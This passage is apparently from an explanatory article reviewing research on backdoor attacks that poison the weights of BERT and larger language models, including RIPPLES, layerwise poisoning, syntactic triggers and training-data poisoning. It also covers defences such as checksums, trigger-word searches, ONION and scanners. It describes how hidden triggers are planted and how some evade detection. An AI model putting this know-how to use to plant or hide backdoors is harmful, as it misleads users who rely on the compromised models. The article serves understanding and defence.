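Kurita and colleagues tested the attack on BERT with three tasks. The victim fine-tuned the model on film review sentences for sentiment, on the OffensEval tweets for toxicity and on the Enron emails for spam. The target classes were favourable, non-toxic and not spam. The triggers were five meaningless strings, "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", each occurring fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books. The researchers added one trigger to each film review sentence, three to each tweet and 30 to each email, in line with average lengths of 11, 32 and 328 words.

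Kurita and coauthors measured the attack's success by the label flip rate, which is the share of test examples from outside the target class that the model puts into the target class after triggers are added. If 100 unfavourable reviews contain the trigger and the model classifies 96 of them as favourable, the rate is 96%. Ordinary mistakes count too, so even an unpoisoned model has a rate above zero.

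The other measure is performance on clean text, measured by accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for toxicity and spam. Macro F1 combines recall and precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct) for each class, then averages the class scores equally.

Each cell below gives the label flip rate, then clean performance, both out of 100.

| Task and attacker's data | Unpoisoned | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
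|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, victim's data | 4.2 / 92.9 | 100 / 91.5 | 100 / 93.1 | 100 / 92.3 |
| Sentiment, IMDb | | 14.5 / 83.1 | 99.8 / 92.7 | 100 / 92.2 |
| Sentiment, Yelp | | 100 / 90.8 | 100 / 92.4 | 100 / 92.3 |
| Sentiment, Amazon | | 100 / 91.4 | 100 / 92.2 | 100 / 92.4 |
| Toxicity, victim's data | 7.3 / 80.2 | 99.2 / 78.3 | 100 / 79.3 | 100 / 79.3 |
| Toxicity, Jigsaw | | 74.2 / 81.2 | 80.4 / 79.4 | 96.7 / 80.7 |
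| Toxicity, Twitter | | 79.5 / 77.3 | 87.1 / 79.7 | 100 / 80.9 |
| Spam, victim's data | 0.4 / 99.0 | 97.1 / 41.0 | 0.4 / 98.8 | 57.8 / 98.8 |
| Spam, Lingspam | | 97.3 / 41.0 | 24.5 / 68.1 | 60.5 / 68.8 |

In sentiment classification, RIPPLES made the model classify every unfavourable review containing the trigger as favourable, whichever dataset the attacker had, and lowered accuracy by less than one point. One review called a film "lifeless", and the model gave it a 0.10% probability of being favourable. Adding the trigger "cf" raised that to practically 100%. The trigger's position made almost no difference in five runs that placed it at random.

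But the simple baseline, BadNet, also reached 100% in three of the four sentiment settings, so a backdoor could survive ordinary fine-tuning without a new technique. In those three settings, the main advantage of RIPPLE and RIPPLES was in clean accuracy, where BadNet lost 1.4 to 2.1 points. BadNet failed only with IMDb, which is odd because IMDb consists of film reviews and should be the closest match to the victim's data. The paper does not explain this. The new methods have a clearer advantage when the victim fine-tunes with a higher learning rate.

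The attack also worked on XLNet, another pre-trained language model. At the same learning rate, RIPPLES flipped 99% to 100% of the unfavourable reviews in all four settings, while BadNet flipped about 95% to 97% in three of them and 50.5% with Yelp data.

When the attacker lacked the victim's data, BadNet and RIPPLe flipped the filter's labels on between 74% and 87% of the toxic tweets, and RIPPLES flipped 97% to 100%. This is the best evidence at default settings that Embedding Surgery improves the attack. In the 2019 paper, altered spellings and padding got about 66% of offensive tweets from OffensEval past BERT. The comparison is rough because the two papers trained and tested their filters differently, but a few meaningless strings worked at least as well as those alterations once the attacker had tampered with the weights.

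Kurita and colleagues also wrote that RIPPLe and RIPPLES harm clean performance less than BadNet on every task, but their table shows an exception. With Jigsaw data, BadNet had the highest clean score of the three, 81.2, higher than even the unpoisoned model's 80.2. A poisoned model is unlikely to be better at the task, and the paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so differences of about a point probably mean little.

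The attack was much weaker on spam detection. BadNet had a flip rate of 97%, but its macro F1 on clean data was only 41.0. A filter that gives every email the same verdict has an F1 of zero for one class, so its macro F1 cannot exceed 50. BadNet had probably learned to call nearly every email genuine, with or without a trigger, and a victim would discard such a filter at once. RIPPLe with the victim's data kept a clean score of 98.8, but its flip rate of 0.4% was the same as the unpoisoned model's, so it had no working backdoor.

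When the attacker had the victim's data, RIPPLES flipped 57.8% of spam and lost only 0.2 points of clean performance. With Lingspam data instead, it flipped 60.5%, but its clean score fell by 30 points to 68.8. Kurita and colleagues therefore had no spam attack that was both effective and hard to notice without the victim's data. They suggested that spam is difficult because the trigger has to outweigh many strong clues, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes.

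Even the Lingspam result depended on some access to the victim's data. In the body of the paper, Kurita and colleagues report using settings chosen on IMDb for every dataset. But according to the appendix, the IMDb value of λ prevented the model from learning the backdoor for spam, so they chose a much smaller one using held-out Enron emails, which an attacker with only Lingspam would not have had.

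### Company names as triggers

Someone who knows about the backdoor has to add a string like "cf" to the text. Kurita and colleagues also tried triggers that other people would write without knowing about the backdoor: the company names Airbnb, Salesforce, Atlassian, Splunk and Nvidia. They used RIPPLES to link these names to favourable sentiment. The label flip rate was 100%, with a clean accuracy of 92%.

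A company could use such a model to make its public reception look better than it is. Anyone who used the model to track opinion would count complaints about the company as praise, and the company would not have to alter the complaints. Kurita and colleagues pointed out that the same method could help or harm a politician or celebrity.

They tested this only when the attacker had the victim's data, and only on film reviews, which seldom mention software companies. A victim who wanted to track opinion about companies would more likely fine-tune on text that mentions them often, with correct labels. The names would then no longer be rare, and fine-tuning would have many chances to correct their embeddings.

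## Whether backdoors can be removed or found: the 2020 proposals and later research

The flip rates near 100% on film reviews came from victims who fine-tuned with a low learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32 examples. Kurita and colleagues also changed the victim's settings one at a time, using a model poisoned with RIPPLES and the victim's own data. The label flip rate stayed at 100% when they added weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, and when they replaced the usual optimiser, Adam, with a simpler one. Raising the learning rate to 0.00005 cut the flip rate to 65.0%. They wrote that smaller batches also weakened the attack, but batches of 8 alone only lowered the rate to 99.7%.

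They then combined the higher learning rate with batches of 8 and tested parts of the attack separately. The table gives the flip rates on film reviews as percentages. An unpoisoned model had a flip rate of 6.3%.

| Method | Victim's data | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (baseline) | 39.5 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 14.7 |
| RIPPLe | 50.5 | 29.6 | 14.3 | 10.3 |
| Embedding Surgery alone | 38.6 | 30.1 | 32.0 | 32.7 |
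| BadNet with Embedding Surgery | 50.7 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 57.2 |
| RIPPLe, then Embedding Surgery | 34.9 | 25.7 | 38.0 | 35.3 |
| RIPPLES (Embedding Surgery, then RIPPLe) | 63.1 | 52.8 | 50.0 | 55.8 |

RIPPLES was the only method that flipped at least half the reviews in every column. RIPPLe on its own did worse than the baseline with Yelp and Amazon data. This may be partly because its penalty relies on an estimate whose error grows with the square of the learning rate, so a rate 2.5 times as high makes the error about six times as large.

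Embedding Surgery seems to contribute more than the penalty. Adding surgery to the baseline raises the average flip rate over the four columns from 22.5% to 43.6%, while adding the penalty raises it only to 26.2%. Using both gives 55.4%. Kurita and colleagues concluded that the two techniques complement each other, because the replaced embedding gives RIPPLe a good starting point. The order matters, since surgery after RIPPLe did no better on average than surgery with no poisoned training. The Amazon column is an exception to their conclusion, because the baseline with surgery slightly beat RIPPLES there, though with lower clean accuracy (89.8% against 91.6%).

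### Aggressive fine-tuning as a countermeasure

Kurita and colleagues suggested that victims could protect themselves by fine-tuning with a learning rate close to the point where the loss diverges, or grows instead of shrinking. An attacker can't get around this just by poisoning the model at the same high rate. When Kurita and colleagues used a rate of 0.00005 for both poisoning and fine-tuning, the flip rate with the victim's data was 60.2%, slightly lower than before.

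This protection is only partial. In toxicity detection, RIPPLES still had a flip rate under the harsher settings of 100% when the attacker had the victim's data, 91.3% with other Twitter data and 81.7% with Jigsaw data. On film reviews, the model still flipped half of the triggered texts, which makes it quite useful to an attacker.

The countermeasure also lowers accuracy. Under the harsher settings, an unpoisoned BERT fell from 92.9% to 90.9% on film reviews. XLNet fell from 93.9% to 85.4%, although the countermeasure worked better on that model, cutting RIPPLES to between 28% and 40%. Kurita and colleagues could not test the countermeasure on spam because the loss diverged at any learning rate above 0.00002.

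A learning rate of 0.00005 is the top of the range that Devlin and colleagues used for BERT, so some victims would use it and weaken a backdoor without knowing it was there.

### Checksums and the trigger-word search

A checksum is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight changes it. A user can detect a tampered copy by comparing the download's checksum with the one the original publisher lists. This protects against an attacker who poses as a mirror of the official download, but not against one who publishes a specialised model under their own name, because a matching checksum shows only that the file is the one its source released. Kurita and colleagues therefore also wanted independent auditors to have a way of finding backdoors.

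Kurita and colleagues proposed looking for rare words with an unusually strong effect, since a good trigger has both properties. The auditor adds each word in the vocabulary to a set of sample texts, measures its flip rate, and plots that rate against the word's frequency in a large collection of books. Most rare words have little effect on the model's predictions, but in the poisoned sentiment and toxicity models, the five triggers had clearly higher flip rates than other words of similar frequency.

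With about 30,000 vocabulary entries and 100 sample sentences, the search takes 3 million model runs, which is feasible for BERT. The search processes about 15 times as many examples as fine-tuning on the sentiment data, which goes through about 200,000, but it doesn't have to calculate gradients. The search needs a working classifier, so an auditor who has only the pre-trained weights must first fine-tune them for a task the attacker might have had in mind.

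The search works less well when the backdoor is weak. On the Enron spam data, where the attack had partly failed, the triggers did not stand out clearly. Kurita and colleagues also expected attackers to move to triggers of several words. Testing all 900 million ordered pairs of vocabulary entries on 100 sentences each would take 90 billion runs.

### Planting the backdoor deeper

The five papers discussed here, from 2020 and 2021, address the limits of the 2020 attack. All of them cite it and use RIPPLe or RIPPLES for comparison.

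In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) addressed both the learning rate and the vocabulary search. Fine-tuning changes BERT's upper layers much more than its lower ones. RIPPLe calculates its poisoning loss from the last layer's output, and the backdoor ends up mainly in the upper layers, where fine-tuning can overwrite it. Li and colleagues calculated the loss at every layer instead, so that the lower layers would respond to the trigger too.

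They fine-tuned the poisoned models at a learning rate of 0.0001, twice the top of the usual range. On film review sentences, with the victim's data, their method had a flip rate of 56.5%, compared with 18.0% for RIPPLe and 8.9% for an unpoisoned model. Its clean accuracy was 89.5%, three points below the unpoisoned model's.

The comparison overstates the new method's advantage because Li and colleagues left out Embedding Surgery. They said including it would be unfair because it changes the embeddings of popular words, but it actually changes the trigger's embedding and only copies from those of popular words. In the 2020 experiments, surgery contributed more to the backdoor's persistence than the penalty did, so the 18.0% probably understates what the full attack would have achieved.

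To defeat the vocabulary search, Li and colleagues used a pair of meaningless strings as the trigger and trained the model to ignore either string alone. The flip rate on film reviews was 54.5%, almost as high as with a single string. On Enron spam, with the victim's data, the pair had a flip rate of 72.4%, compared with 20.4% for RIPPLe. Li and colleagues had not expected the pair to do better than a single string, and suggested that learning the connection between the two strings made the backdoor harder to erase.

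Their spam results are also relevant to the countermeasure, because some training setups evidently allow higher learning rates on spam. They fine-tuned an unpoisoned spam filter at a learning rate of 0.00005, at which Kurita and colleagues had found that the loss diverged, and it scored 99.0.

### Attacking with less knowledge of the task

The attacker in the 2020 paper needs labelled examples of the victim's task or a similar one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* that an attacker with a finished classifier does not need them. They changed only the trigger's row in BERT's table of input embeddings, training that row on ordinary Wikipedia text with the trigger added. The attack succeeded on 100% of the film review sentences.

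Clean accuracy stayed at exactly 92.55% because a text without the trigger never uses the altered row. The baseline method retrained the whole model on the same Wikipedia text, which reduced its accuracy to 62.39%.

Yang and colleagues tested the Wikipedia version only on finished classifiers, with no fine-tuning afterwards, so it doesn't show that weight poisoning can work without task data. In their tests with fine-tuning, they had trained the embedding on sentiment data. In the hardest of those tests, the attacker had short film review sentences and the victim fine-tuned on long IMDb reviews. The single altered embedding succeeded on 98.33% of reviews without lowering clean accuracy, while RIPPLES succeeded on 98.21% but lowered clean accuracy by almost five points. The result supports the expectation in the 2020 paper that fine-tuning barely changes the embeddings of rare words.

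Yang and colleagues recommended a check much like the trigger-word search. It involves adding each rare word to a few clean test sentences and looking for one that makes the model assign them all to the same class. The check should work well against their own attack, which depends on a single word with a very strong effect.

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, designed an attack that doesn't require the attacker to know the victim's task. They trained BERT to produce one fixed list of numbers for the special symbol at the start of the text, which classifiers rely on, whenever the trigger was present. Whatever task the victim chooses, the output layer then tends to receive the same numbers for every text with that trigger and give those texts the same label.

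However, the attacker cannot know in advance which label that will be. Shen and colleagues therefore planted several triggers with different lists of numbers, hoping each would produce a different label. With eight triggers, they reached 95% of the labels on average in a news dataset with four topics, and 67.8% in a YouTube dataset with nine.

Shen and colleagues measured a backdoor's strength by how many times the trigger had to appear before the label changed. On IMDb reviews, the average was 1.53 for their own method and 4.03 for RIPPLES. On short film review sentences, one appearance was enough with either method. The RIPPLES models had learned their backdoor from those short sentences, which may explain some of their weakness on long reviews. Shen and colleagues also tested the RIPPLES models on abuse and spam detection, tasks for which the 2020 attacker would have used different data.

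Shen and colleagues also uploaded a backdoored model to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and reported it to the company, which confirmed the threat. Kurita and colleagues had only described how a poisoned model might reach its victims.

### Words that look out of place

A string like "cf" stands out in the middle of a film review, and *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this to defend against backdoors. It cleans the text before the suspect model processes it and leaves the model unchanged. The defence removes each word in turn and uses GPT-2 to measure how much the perplexity falls, meaning how much more predictable the remaining text becomes. If the perplexity falls a lot, the defence deletes that word.

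ONION lowered the success rate of RIPPLES from 100% to 62.3% on film reviews, from 100% to 50.2% on offensive tweets and from 98.9% to 64.4% on news. Clean accuracy fell by about one point on average across all the attacks tested. The defence does not require knowledge of the trigger or access to the weights, but most RIPPLES attacks still succeeded on film reviews and news.

Qi and colleagues examined why some attacks still succeeded in a test of the simpler BadNet attack. ONION missed the trigger in 222 of 912 film reviews, and the attack succeeded on all of those. When ONION deleted the trigger, the model still gave the attacker's answer 18% of the time. ONION also deleted about 0.6 normal words per review, mostly rare ones, with little effect on accuracy. A company name used as a trigger would probably be harder for ONION to catch, since a name can fit naturally into a sentence.

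In *Hidden Killer*, a group with the same lead author (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) then used sentence structure as the trigger, which left no odd word to delete. A program rewrites "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", and the model learns to react to the opening clause. After clean fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on 91.5% of film reviews and on over 99% of both the offensive tweets and the news articles.

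ONION reduced the success rate of the sentence-rewriting backdoor by less than 1.2 points on average. When annotators tried to pick out altered film reviews, their F1 score was 72.5 for inserted words and 9.9 for rewritten sentences. Searching the vocabulary cannot find the trigger either, because no particular word activates the backdoor.

Qi and colleagues weakened the attack by rewriting every incoming text into a common sentence structure. This cut the attack's success rate on film reviews to 56.6%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean text by about ten points, and they considered the method impractical. The 2024 paper *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* instead replaces words in the text to expose triggers based on structure.

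### Large generative models

The 2020 attack, RIPPLES, still appears in a 2025 survey of threats to large language models, *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives*. The survey describes it alongside layerwise poisoning and BadEdit, a newer method that plants backdoors through targeted edits to a model's weights.

Other researchers have studied hidden triggers planted by an attacker who does not edit the weights and only gets poisoned text into the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a certain percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues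 found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tested. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

Checksums are no help here. The publisher is honest and the file is genuine, but the backdoor is in it anyway.

Generative models have also changed the search for unknown triggers, because they can produce text as well as classify it. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has the suspect model generate text, which may reproduce poisoned examples memorised in training, then looks for recurring strings and ranks them as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged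 one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor of that kind, triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short texts generated by the model related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered a single backdoor, but it suggests that memorised text is a poor guide when the trigger is a manner of writing instead of a fixed string.

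Researchers still use Kurita and colleagues' idea of searching the whole vocabulary for triggers. *TokenScanner* (2026) applies it to LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a larger model, in this case an image generator. When a trigger consisted of several tokens, the search found pieces of it, and most of those pieces activated the backdoor by themselves. This makes longer triggers less of an obstacle than the figure of 90 billion runs implies, at least when the attacker has not done what Li and colleagues did and trained the model to ignore the pieces.

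Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks the vocabulary for likely trigger tokens without running the suspect model. The method calculates a statistic from the fine-tuned weights, and its top candidate is one of the trigger's tokens. It needs no sample texts and no guess about the task. But an attacker who knows how the method works can defeat it by training the backdoor into other parts of the model and making unrelated changes to the part it scans. Khilar's method then found the trigger in none of 16 models. In the eight models where the unrelated changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

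Finding a trigger and disabling it are separate problems. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German when the input contains a trigger. Many internal features responded reliably to the trigger, which made them good detectors, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off certain features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, could stop it.

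Researchers still test new removal methods on the old triggers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses three attacks, including *Hidden Killer*, whose triggers are sentence structures, and one that inserts rare words into text. It calls the rare-word attack BadNet and credits it to the 2017 paper by Gu and others. That paper described attacks on image classifiers, and the text version that later researchers adopted as a baseline came from Kurita and colleagues.
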